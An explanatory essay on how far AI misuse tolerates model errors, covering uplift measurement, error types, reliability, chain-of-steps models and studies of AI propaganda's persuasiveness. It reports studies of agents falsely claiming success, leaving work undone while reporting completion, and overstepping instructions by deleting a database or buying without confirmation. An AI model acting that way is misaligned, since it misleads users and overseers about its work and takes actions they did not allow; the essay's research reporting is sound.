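# Why some misuses of AI tolerate errors and others do not

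## Misuse, uplift and the ways AI models go wrong

AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude write text and computer code and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer, and some of what they produce is wrong. How much a mistake matters depends on the task. A wrong fact in one of a million leaflets does the sender almost no harm, while one wrong part can stop a machine from working. The same is true when someone uses a model to do harm. A propagandist trying to flood a social network with posts and a thief trying to break into a well-guarded computer network may use the same model, with the same rate of mistakes, and the mistakes may well ruin the break-in but barely affect the propaganda. *Error tolerance*, a convenient but nonstandard term, is how far a misuse can still achieve the attacker's aim when some of the AI's output is wrong.

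### Misuse, uplift and baseline

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm. This excludes a lawyer who unknowingly cites a court case that an AI invented, and damage that an AI system does without anyone intending it. Because misuse is deliberate, what counts as an error depends on the person's aim. The model makes no error when it writes a false story that a propagandist asked for, but it does make one if the propagandist asks for a post in Portuguese and it writes something no Portuguese speaker would.

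Whether an AI model makes misuse more dangerous depends on what the person could have done without it. Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with the other tools available to them, usually the internet. Researchers measure it by comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't. The baseline is what the second group can use.

The uplift measured for an AI model depends on what the comparison group can use, as a harmless example with invented numbers shows. Sixty adults who have never repaired a bicycle each get an afternoon to fix one with a broken gear cable. Thirty of them, chosen by lottery, may use only the internet, and the other thirty may use the internet and an AI model. Twelve people in the internet group (40%) and eighteen in the AI group (60%) get the gears working, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. If the comparison group had only the printed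 manual and six of them succeeded, the uplift would be 40 points, even though the model is the same. If the comparison group could phone a bicycle mechanic, the uplift might disappear or turn negative.

The choice of which outcome to measure matters as much as the choice of baseline. If the organisers had set a written quiz about gear cables, the AI group might have done far better on it without repairing any more bicycles.

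The word "uplift" causes trouble because organisations use it for different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, compares several usages. The think tank RAND counts any gain in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK government's AI testing institute reserves "uplift studies" for research on how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a similar focus (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, seldom uses the word, and has used it to mean the improvement from one model version to the next rather than a gain in human performance.

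They propose a fill-in sentence that names the people and the task, the access to AI, the size of the change, the outcome, the comparison condition and the period. The bicycle result can be stated this way: among adults who had never repaired a bicycle, access to the model raised the share who fixed a gear cable in one afternoon by 20 percentage points over the internet alone. "The model gives 20% uplift" leaves most of these details out. They also point out that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas access to AI can have no effect or a negative one. A model that gives a beginner confident but wrong instructions could leave the beginner worse off than a search engine would.

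### Four kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is a **false statement**. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how a New York City government chatbot gave businesses advice that was illegal to follow. Laypeople have trouble catching such errors because they mostly ask about things they don't know, and a wrong answer sounds as fluent and confident as a right one. They can check the answer elsewhere, but they will do so only if something makes them suspicious or the stakes are high.

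**Incoherent text** contains sentences that contradict each other, or paragraphs that drift off their subject and break off. Anyone who can read the language can spot this and fix it by deleting the text and asking again. Many people picture this failure when they hear that AI is unreliable, but it does the least damage to a user who is paying any attention.

The other two kinds occur in AI agents, which are models with tools that let them act, for example by editing files, sending email or changing a booking. In a **failed action**, the agent doesn't do what the user wanted, or does something else. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A layperson can often notice a failed action, because a program crashes or an unexpected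 charge appears on a card, though sometimes only after the damage is done.

A **false report of success** removes that visible sign, because the agent fails but says in its final message that the job is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer $686 has been refunded to their card when the airline's database has no record of a refund. The customer leaves satisfied and finds out weeks later, or never.

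Advani measured how often agents claim success after failing, using 9,876 recorded runs in which agents from eight model families dealt with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these failures, or 36%, the agent claimed success in its closing message. In another 44%, it admitted failure or handed the customer over, and the remaining messages were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases, and a hand check of 200 agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases. False claims of success occurred in only about 6% of all runs, but the 36% matters more because the customers whose requests failed are the ones who need the warning.

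False success made up 45% of failures in the airline setting and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of things independently of the agent. This fits the guess that false reports persist where nobody else can check them. Advani is cautious about this explanation because only one setting allowed such checks, and it may differ from the others in other ways.

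Those agents ran on models that were about a year old by December 2026, but later work suggests that the problem persists. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), published in September, reports that agents given sets of files to review left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. In November, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) added cases that a fairly careful user would miss. One agent announced "All tasks complete" after two relevant tests had passed, although its code skipped part of the required work for some databases.

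Users catch some of agents' false reports. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' own accounts of agent failures and found 679 (10.3%) in which an agent misreported its actions. One user discovered later that an agent had left one of fifteen files untouched. Such counts include only the false reports that somebody noticed, so they are little help in estimating how many were missed.

Asking a second model to check the work may not help the user much. Advani tried five models as judges, with several styles of instruction. On the customer-service runs, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of true successes from false ones. The judges relied on confident closing language, which false successes also contain. Simple word-frequency classifiers did much better, at 0.83, but training them requires examples with known answers, which an ordinary user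 doesn't have.

Pictures can mislead in the same way. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety on how well AI does freelance work, includes an architecture job in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive view of a redesigned bathroom. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A client would see the flaws only by opening the model file in the right software.

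A layperson can nearly always catch incoherent text, and can catch a failed action when it leaves a trace. False statements and false reports of success mostly go unnoticed unless the layperson can check them without relying on the model.

### Capability and reliability

A user needs to know both how often a model errs and whether its errors fall in the same places each time. An average score doesn't show the second. Capability is what a model can do at its best or on average, while reliability is how consistently it does it across repeated attempts and different users.

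Suppose two models each attempt the same ten tasks many times. One solves the same eight tasks every time and never solves the other two. The other has an 80% chance of solving each task on each run. Both average 80%, but they differ in what Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency. To calculate it, they take the share of runs that succeed on each task, *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

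| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Expected share of tasks solved in all of five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Expected share of tasks solved at least once in five runs | 80% | over 99% |

Which model is better depends on the user. The steady model suits someone who needs the same job done correctly five times in a row, as long as they avoid the two tasks it cannot do. The erratic model will get through almost anything eventually, so it is better for someone who can try five times and recognise the good result. Recognising the good result is the difficult part, for the reasons above.

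Models can also be inconsistent across users, since two people rarely phrase a request in the same words. Rabanser and colleagues found that for many models a harmless rewording changed whether the agent succeeded. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistance and customer service tasks, running each task five times. They also scored whether a model's stated confidence matched its results and how well it handled faults in its tools. Accuracy rose a good deal over those 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any in general assistance. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

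The study used only two sets of tasks, which the researchers acknowledge is a narrow base, and the newest models of late 2026 came out too late to be included. Still, it gives good reason not to infer reliability from a capability score. In the researchers' view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, where a person checks its work, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

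### How good the leading models are in late 2026

In the October 2026 round of its tests, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, building data tools and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, one attempt per task and no human help. The leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to grade an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call that "still a failed task", because Epoch would have sent back every piece of this work.

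One failure combines several of the errors above. Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about what those models could do. A reader without the technical background would have had no reason to doubt this false result.

The newer models in the November round did not change the conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models also rated their own output above better human work, which is a weakness when they have to check themselves.

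These scores probably understate the models somewhat. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, so the test leaves out some of what AI already does well. The October scores also come from one attempt per task, so they measure capability but not consistency. Repeated runs of a video game show that a model's reliability can depend heavily on difficulty. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of *Slay the Spire* at the base difficulty and 17% at the hardest.

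AI models do less well on paid freelance work, but they are improving faster there. The Center for AI Safety had human evaluators compare AI work with that of paid professionals in fields from architecture to audio. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. Less than eight months earlier, the best model did so on 2.5%.

All of these tests judge work by whether an employer or client would accept it. Some misuse has to meet a standard at least as strict, because a device will not function and an attack on a defended network will not succeed if the work behind it is only 82% right. Spam does not have to meet that standard, because it goes to a very large number of people, most of whom would never have answered anyway. Models are improving quickly but still make mistakes that their users do not see, which leaves open the question of which harms those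 mistakes help prevent.

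## What it means for a misuse to tolerate errors

Whether a mistake stops a misuse depends first on what the attacker wants. Suppose two people each ask a model for a hundred angry comments about a town council, and ten come out garbled. One wants to flood the council's comment page so that nobody can find the real complaints. This misuse tolerates the errors, because garbled comments fill the page about as well as good ones. The other person wants to change a councillor's mind by posing as a hundred separate residents, and that misuse doesn't tolerate the errors because a few garbled comments could give the scheme away.

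A rough measure of error tolerance is the attacker's expected gain from the model's actual output divided by their expected gain if every output were correct. If one output in ten is wrong, a misuse that still brings the attacker 90% of the gain from error-free output tolerates errors well, while one that brings only 12% does not. This ratio has no agreed cut-off and changes with the error rate, but it helps separate error tolerance from some things people easily confuse with it.

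A misuse's tolerance for errors is separate from its severity, which is how much harm it does when it works. A call to attack a minority can lead to deaths even if it is full of spelling mistakes, while a forged ticket to a school play does almost no harm and fails if the barcode doesn't scan. Tolerance is also separate from difficulty. Copying out a forty-digit number is easy, but one wrong digit spoils it. Writing a hit song is very hard, but the song can still succeed with a clumsy rhyme in the second verse.

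An expert is more likely than a beginner to spot a wrong answer before relying on it, so the same task can tolerate more errors when an expert does it. Assigning a single level of tolerance to a whole field such as hacking therefore makes little sense.

A misuse's tolerance for errors also doesn't determine how much uplift a model gives. The uplift may be small for a very tolerant misuse, since someone who can get by with bad leaflets could have written them alone. And a person can gain a lot from a model on an intolerant task if the model is right often enough.

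In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) propose a way to judge how likely people are to misuse a given AI system. They ask whether the system can do the harmful task even once, then how well it does it (including quality, robustness, cost and improvement over other methods), and finally whether people use it that way in practice. A system that produces one usable result in fifty tries passes the first test. Whether it helps an attacker depends on whether they can tolerate the forty-nine failures and can tell which try worked.

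### Many separate attempts

An attempt is one try at achieving the attacker's aim, such as sending one message or carrying out one project. A misuse tolerates errors best when it consists of many attempts that each take little effort and can succeed without the others. Suppose a choir mails leaflets to *N* households, and each leaflet has a chance *q* of bringing in a singer. The expected number of new singers is *N* × *q*, which is 10 for a million leaflets with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each.

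Now suppose an AI model wrote the leaflets and garbled one in ten, and nobody answers a garbled one. The choir can expect 9 singers instead of 10, and can get back to 10 by mailing about 111,000 more leaflets. If postage is cheap, the model's errors add little expense.

The average of 10 holds whether or not the leaflets succeed independently, but independence affects how far the actual number may stray from it. If each household decides on its own, the chance that the choir gets nobody is about 1 in 22,000. If the model put the same wrong telephone number on every leaflet, the choir will certainly get nobody. Sending more leaflets makes up for errors scattered among them, but not for an error they all share.

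### Steps that must all succeed

A chain is a series of steps that must all succeed for the attempt to succeed. For example, a beginner might build a pendulum clock by following twenty steps from a model. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the builder can't repair mistakes, then a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With a 10% error rate per step, the same rate that lost the choir one singer in ten, the clock works 12% of the time. With a 1% error rate, it works 82% of the time.

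*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to estimate how long a chain of steps a model can complete. The model's chance of success falls to one half after about ln(0.5) / ln(*p*) steps, which is 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of a few points in an average score can therefore multiply the length of task a model can finish. A misuse that does not tolerate errors may look hopeless for one generation of models and feasible for a later one, without a large change in scores.

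Economists had this idea long before anyone applied it to AI. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model, a firm's expected output is

*k*^α × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *n* × *B*

where *k* is the firm's capital, α sets how much capital adds, *n* is the number of tasks, and *B* is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if everyone did their task perfectly. Each *q* is a worker's skill at one task, and Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently. Because the skills multiply, halving skill in only two tasks, say accounting and machine maintenance, cuts output by 75%.

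In the model, quantity also can't replace quality within a chain, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones adds a second kind of work, called "Foolproof", where quantity can replace quality. For example, two mediocre gardeners can provide as much service as one excellent gardener. This distinction is close to the one between intolerant and tolerant misuse, although both economists wanted to explain why some countries are so much richer than others, not how attackers operate.

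In Kremer's model, *q* measures the share of a product's value that survives a worker's contribution, so a *q* of 0.9 can describe a worker who ruins one product in ten or one who takes 10% off the value of every product. Twenty workers of either sort leave 12% of the value on average. A firm with thousands of products to sell may not care which sort it has, but a person who needs one working clock does. With the first sort, they get a perfect clock about one time in eight, while with the second they always get a clock worth 12% of a perfect one. Whether a product that poor is good enough depends on the aim, which is why a leaflet and a clock differ even if the same share of each is wrong.

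The number of steps also depends partly on how the job is described. Kremer points out that a waiter's work can count as one task with a *q* of 0.97, or as three tasks (ordering, serving and payment) with a *q* of about 0.99 each. Splitting a job more finely doesn't make it riskier. A longer chain is less likely to succeed only if it adds new things that can go wrong, so a claim that some misuse "takes twenty steps" means little without an estimate of how hard the steps are.

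### How well the chain formula fits AI models

The formula assumes that a model's accuracy stays the same from step to step and that one error doesn't make another more likely. Neither assumption is exactly true. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words appeared one at a time. The models had the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of the best model in this test, which had to answer without reasoning first, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

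To find out why, the researchers edited the record of a model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the worse the model did on later steps. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. One of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and it was more than a year old by late 2026. Errors that spread from step to step are therefore probably a smaller problem for current models than they were for earlier ones, at least on tasks this simple.

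Evidence from more realistic tasks is harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, records how often they complete software tasks that take people from minutes to many hours. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. This is the chain formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a three-hour task would then have an 80% chance of completing a task of about one hour. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in 2026 because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the rate of failure falls as a task goes on, so that agents do better on very long tasks and worse on short ones than a constant rate predicts.

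If that is right, the simple formula underestimates the chances of an attacker who would settle for an occasional success at a long task, and overestimates those of one who needs a shorter task to work nearly every time. But the data may not show how the failure rate changes within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Agents fail quickly at the unforgiving tasks, so those still running after an hour are mostly working on the forgiving ones, and the failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. The curve is even compatible with a rate that rises within each task.

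Zhao gave two reasoning models the same task at two lengths and scored only the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on those steps when the task was twice as long. The longer task came with longer lists, which accounted for the largest part of the drop. The task was synthetic, so the size of the effect may differ in real work, but the result does mean that a model may do a step worse within a larger project than in isolation. Multiplying step scores from separate tests could therefore overstate how well a model will do on the whole project.

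People also differ in accuracy, which has the opposite effect. Suppose half of all clock builders get each step right 99% of the time and the other half 81% of the time. The average is 90%, but 42% of the clocks run, compared with the 12% that the formula gives when every builder is at 90%. Nearly all the working clocks come from the better half. An average accuracy can hide a small group of users who can manage a long chain quite well.

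### Noticing an error in time

So far we have assumed that the clock builder cannot fix a mistake. In practice, people redo things that have visibly gone wrong, and this changes the calculation more than almost anything else.

Let *d* be the share of errors that the builder notices, and suppose they can redo a step for free. Each try at a step ends in one of three ways. The step is right, with probability *p*. It is wrong and the builder notices, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, and they try again. Or it is wrong and the builder carries on regardless, which is an unnoticed error, a mistake the user does not recognise before relying on it. Adding up the chances of getting it right on the first try, the second, the third and so on gives

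*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* and *d* both at 0.9, each step now succeeds 98.9% of the time, and the chance of finishing the twenty-step clock rises from 12% to about 80%. The formula assumes that steps and retries are independent, that a retry is as likely to work as the first try, and that the builder never throws out good work.

The chance of finishing twenty steps under these assumptions is as follows.

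| Errors the builder notices | Model right 70% of the time | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 12% | 82% |
| Half | 2% | 34% | 90% |
| Nine in ten | 43% | 80% | 98% |

A builder who notices nine errors in ten does better with the 70% model than a builder who notices none does with the 90% model. A model's accuracy score is therefore of little use for predicting whether a chain will succeed unless we also know who is using the model. The comparison also depends heavily on the retry assumption. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, like the steady model described earlier, the builder knows that something is wrong but not how to fix it.

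How soon the builder discovers a mistake also matters. Feedback is information that tells the attacker, or here the builder, whether a step worked. Suppose each step still goes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the builder eventually discovers every mistake. If the builder sees each mistake at once and can redo just that step, a working clock takes about 22 steps of labour on average. If the builder sees each mistake at once but has to start the clock over, it takes about 72. If the builder learns of mistakes only when the finished clock fails to run, it takes about 165, and the builder may still not know which step went wrong.

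Kremer illustrates a version of the middle case with Rembrandt's workshop. One assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. Checking between stages kept him from wasting time on a bad canvas. The model also implies that the most skilled workers belong at the end of the chain, since a late mistake destroys more work than an early one.

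Checking for errors can cost money even where the errors do little damage. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of the models of its day, identified reliability as the bottleneck for using them to write disinformation. If people have to edit the text heavily, the cost and risk may be comparable to those of hiring writers. Models have improved a great deal since, and the argument applies only to a propagandist who insists on edited text. But it shows that "noticed and retried freely" is an assumption about money as well as skill, because someone who must hire an expert to notice the errors has to pay to get the 80%.

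### Starting the whole attempt again

An attacker who fails may be able to start over. If each full attempt succeeds with probability *P*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*N*. A clock builder with a 2% chance of success per clock has a 64% chance of at least one working clock after fifty attempts, and would need 114 attempts to reach 90%. Whether this counts as tolerance depends on how much time and material each clock takes. A 2% success rate is workable for someone who can build fifty cardboard clocks in an afternoon, but not for someone who needs a month and a lot of brass for each one.

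Independence matters even more here than in the chain. Suppose the model's plan has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that makes every clock fail, and without the flaw each clock has a 4% chance of running. The average is still 2% per clock, but the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds falls from 64% to about 44%. If the flaw is 98% likely and a clock without it always runs, the average is again 2%, but fifty attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

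Repeated attempts by a real model on the same task tend to go the same way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results with a statistical model that gives less weight to cases with many repeated runs, because those runs carry redundant information. According to Zhao, they also observed that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. An attacker who runs the same agent on the same job fifty times will therefore usually gain less than the formula predicts. Changing the approach between attempts could bring the gain closer to the prediction, if the attacker has some idea of what to change.

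A failed attempt can also prevent later ones. Suppose the builder has a 10% chance of giving up for good after each failed clock. If *c* is that chance, attempts are independent, and nothing else limits their number, the probability of ever succeeding is *P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*c*). For *P* = 2% this is 17%, compared with near certainty for a builder who never gives up. An attacker might be stopped by an arrest, a lack of money, or a target who noticed the first attempt and is now on guard. A misuse can tolerate a very low success rate if failures don't prevent further attempts, but even a modest chance of being stopped after each failure removes most of that advantage.

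### Who gets to the end of a chain

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson published a risk model with this structure in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), before language models were a serious concern. They wanted to know whether a deliberate biological attack would more likely come from the many people with few resources or from the few actors with a great deal of power. In their simple risk chain model, an actor must pass through *N* independent steps between the intention and the event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, and power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

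Under the model, if an event did occur, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source. When steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines how far an actor gets.

Clockmaking is an example of why the number of steps has such a strong effect. Suppose a thousand beginners get each step right 70% of the time and ten masters get it right 99% of the time. Each person attempts one clock, the steps are independent, and mistakes can't be repaired. On the twenty-step clock, the beginners would finish about 0.8 clocks in total on average, and the masters about 8. With the same skills, on a simple five-step model, the beginners would finish about 168 and the masters fewer than 10.

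If nineteen steps each succeed 90% of the time and the hardest step succeeds 10% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 1.4% of the time. Perfect help with the nineteen easier steps raises that to only 10%. An AI model that is excellent at most of a task but poor at one essential part may therefore add less than its average score suggests.

Sandberg and Nelson conclude that the steps should be hard enough and difficult to bypass. Their model describes who would be responsible if an event happened, not how likely the event is, and its answer depends on the assumed curves and on the steps being independent. An actor who is good at one step is probably good at the next, and the model accounts for this by giving each actor a single level of power. It doesn't account for someone who is strong in one area and helpless in another, though an AI that fills particular gaps might help that person most.

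### Two cases that strain the definition

Many misuses combine a stage that tolerates errors with one that doesn't, so it may not be obvious whether the misuse as a whole tolerates them. Suppose a clockmaking teacher mails a million leaflets, ten people sign up, and each tries to build the twenty-step clock with a 90% chance of getting each step right. The expected number of working clocks is *N* × *q* × *pⁿ*, or about 1.2, and if the pupils and their steps are independent, there is about a 70% chance of at least one. Garbling a tenth of the leaflets lowers the expected number only to 1.1. The accuracy of the building instructions matters much more, since at 99% per step the same ten pupils would finish about 8 clocks. At 90% per step, the teacher would have to mail nearly seven million leaflets to get that many.

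With cheap enough postage, though, the teacher could do exactly that. The mailing supplies new pupils to replace those who fail, so the stage that tolerates few errors on its own can tolerate more. Reversing the order removes this benefit. If the teacher must first build one clock and then advertise copies of it to a million households, ten buyers will come if the clock runs and none if it doesn't. The expected number of buyers is again 1.2, but the chance of getting any drops from 70% to 12%.

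Some frauds begin with a mass mailing and continue in a long conversation with whoever replies. If the fraudster doesn't care who the victim is, the mailing can supply new victims to replace those lost through errors in the conversation. But if the fraudster wants one particular person's money, the mailing supplies no replacements, and the fraud tolerates only as many errors as the conversation does. It is better to judge each stage separately and then check whether an earlier stage can make up for failures in a later one.

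The definition has a different problem when an error defeats the attacker but still hurts the victim. If a swindler uses an AI agent to move $1,000 out of someone's bank account and the agent sends it to a stranger, the swindler gets nothing. By the definition, the misuse did not tolerate the error, but the victim has still lost the money. Bugs in some real malware have similarly increased the damage.

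The victim's expected harm is *P* × *H*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *H*₂, where *H*₁ is the average harm when the attack succeeds and *H*₂ is the average harm when it fails. If the swindler succeeds 12% of the time and half of the failures send the money astray, the swindler can expect to gain $120 per attempt and the victim to lose $560. A more reliable agent would raise both figures in this example, but counting only successful thefts would miss most of the victim's loss.

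Low tolerance for errors could still protect people indirectly if the swindler sees how little comes in and gives up. That depends on the swindler wanting money. Someone who only wanted to ruin the victim would regard the misdirected transfer as a success, so for that person the same misuse tolerates the error.

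## Propaganda: why inaccurate text can still persuade

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers concluded that errors in their new language model, GPT-3, still hindered its misuse. They had been monitoring online forums where people of low or moderate skill discussed misinformation, malware and fraud. Discussion of misuse had increased after OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-2, in 2019, but since then the researchers had seen less experimentation and no successful deployments. They judged that the threat from these people was not immediate, but that significant improvements in reliability could change this. The threat analysts they consulted had also seen no discernible change in the activities of state-backed groups.

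"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the example of a social media disinformation bot that writes reliable posts 99% of the time and incoherent ones 1% of the time. The bot saves labour, but a person still has to filter its posts, which limits how large the operation can grow. This filtering is necessary only if publishing the incoherent posts would harm the operation. If readers just scroll past them, the propagandist can publish everything the bot writes.

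Some propagandists have since published AI-generated text with very little filtering. In September 2023, a website with ties to Russia began publishing articles that GPT-3 had rewritten, and a few still contained the model's own notes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh whose software produced fake news in fixed batches with minimal human oversight. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that misused AI since February 2024, a figure that covers scams and hacking as well as covert propaganda.

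### Many different texts will do

An article against sanctions can get its dates wrong or invent its evidence and still do what a propagandist wants. It fails if it makes the wrong point, or if readers can't follow it or don't believe it. Thousands of possible articles would meet these requirements, whereas few answers to a request for a bridge design would hold the weight.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, measured how often propaganda written by GPT-3 persuaded readers. They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Russian or Iranian state backing, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the main claim of each original article, such as the claim that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Agreement was 24.4%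 among people who had read nothing on the topic, 47.4% among those who had read the original propaganda, and 43.5% among those who had read a GPT-3 article.

Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles never made the intended claim. When the researchers excluded them, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate for the original propaganda. The GPT-3 articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points with the two failures included and by 21.2 points without them. By the previous section's definition of error tolerance, a propagandist who published all 18 would therefore have kept roughly 90% of the effect. The share of the effect lost was close to the share of articles that failed, as with the choir's leaflets.

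The human-written propaganda wasn't very good either. It contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7% of its readers found it trustworthy, yet it nearly doubled agreement with its claims. A propagandist's model therefore has a low standard to meet. The experiment overstates how persuasive both kinds of text would be in practice, because people answered right after reading an article the researchers had given them.

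Propaganda can tolerate even more errors when it is repeated. People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how campaigns have exploited this effect by posting the same message repeatedly, and considers what happens when a model rewords the message each time. The individual paraphrases don't have to be well written, because even a clumsy one repeats the claim.

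### Readers who look for falsehoods and readers who don't

People can spot much false text when asked to. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, quizzed 697 people on tweets about subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Participants scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3. They were no better than chance at telling which tweets GPT-3 had written.

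GPT-3's small advantage came after some filtering. The model produced what the researchers wanted for only 80 of 102 requests for false tweets, and they used only tweets that fitted the request. The quiz also told people that some tweets were false and asked them to find those. Few people read their social media feeds that way, so a score of about 0.9 is probably near the best ordinary readers would do at spotting false tweets in their feeds, at least on well-known myths like these.

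For less familiar claims, the best evidence comes from political conversations with chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

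The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, while one told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. But telling the most persuasive models to use facts and evidence also made them less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. The researchers estimated that a propagandist who combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

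The falsehoods look like a by-product of producing many claims quickly, and the data don't show that lying persuades better than telling the truth. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. A training method that made other models' claims about 5 points more accurate didn't noticeably change their persuasiveness. After the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones made no detectable difference.

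The falsehoods did little to reduce the chatbot's persuasiveness, which is enough to show that propaganda can tolerate some errors. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so we don't know from this experiment how people would respond to a chatbot that was wrong most of the time.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, supports the same conclusion. It compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had prepared in advance. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about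 37, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

Across the 13 groups and conditions, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. If people had been discounting the false claims, the number of accurate ones should have been the better predictor. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one). Thirteen is a small number of conditions to compare, and the researchers didn't vary accuracy on its own. Still, two large studies have now looked for signs that inaccuracy makes text less persuasive and found hardly any.

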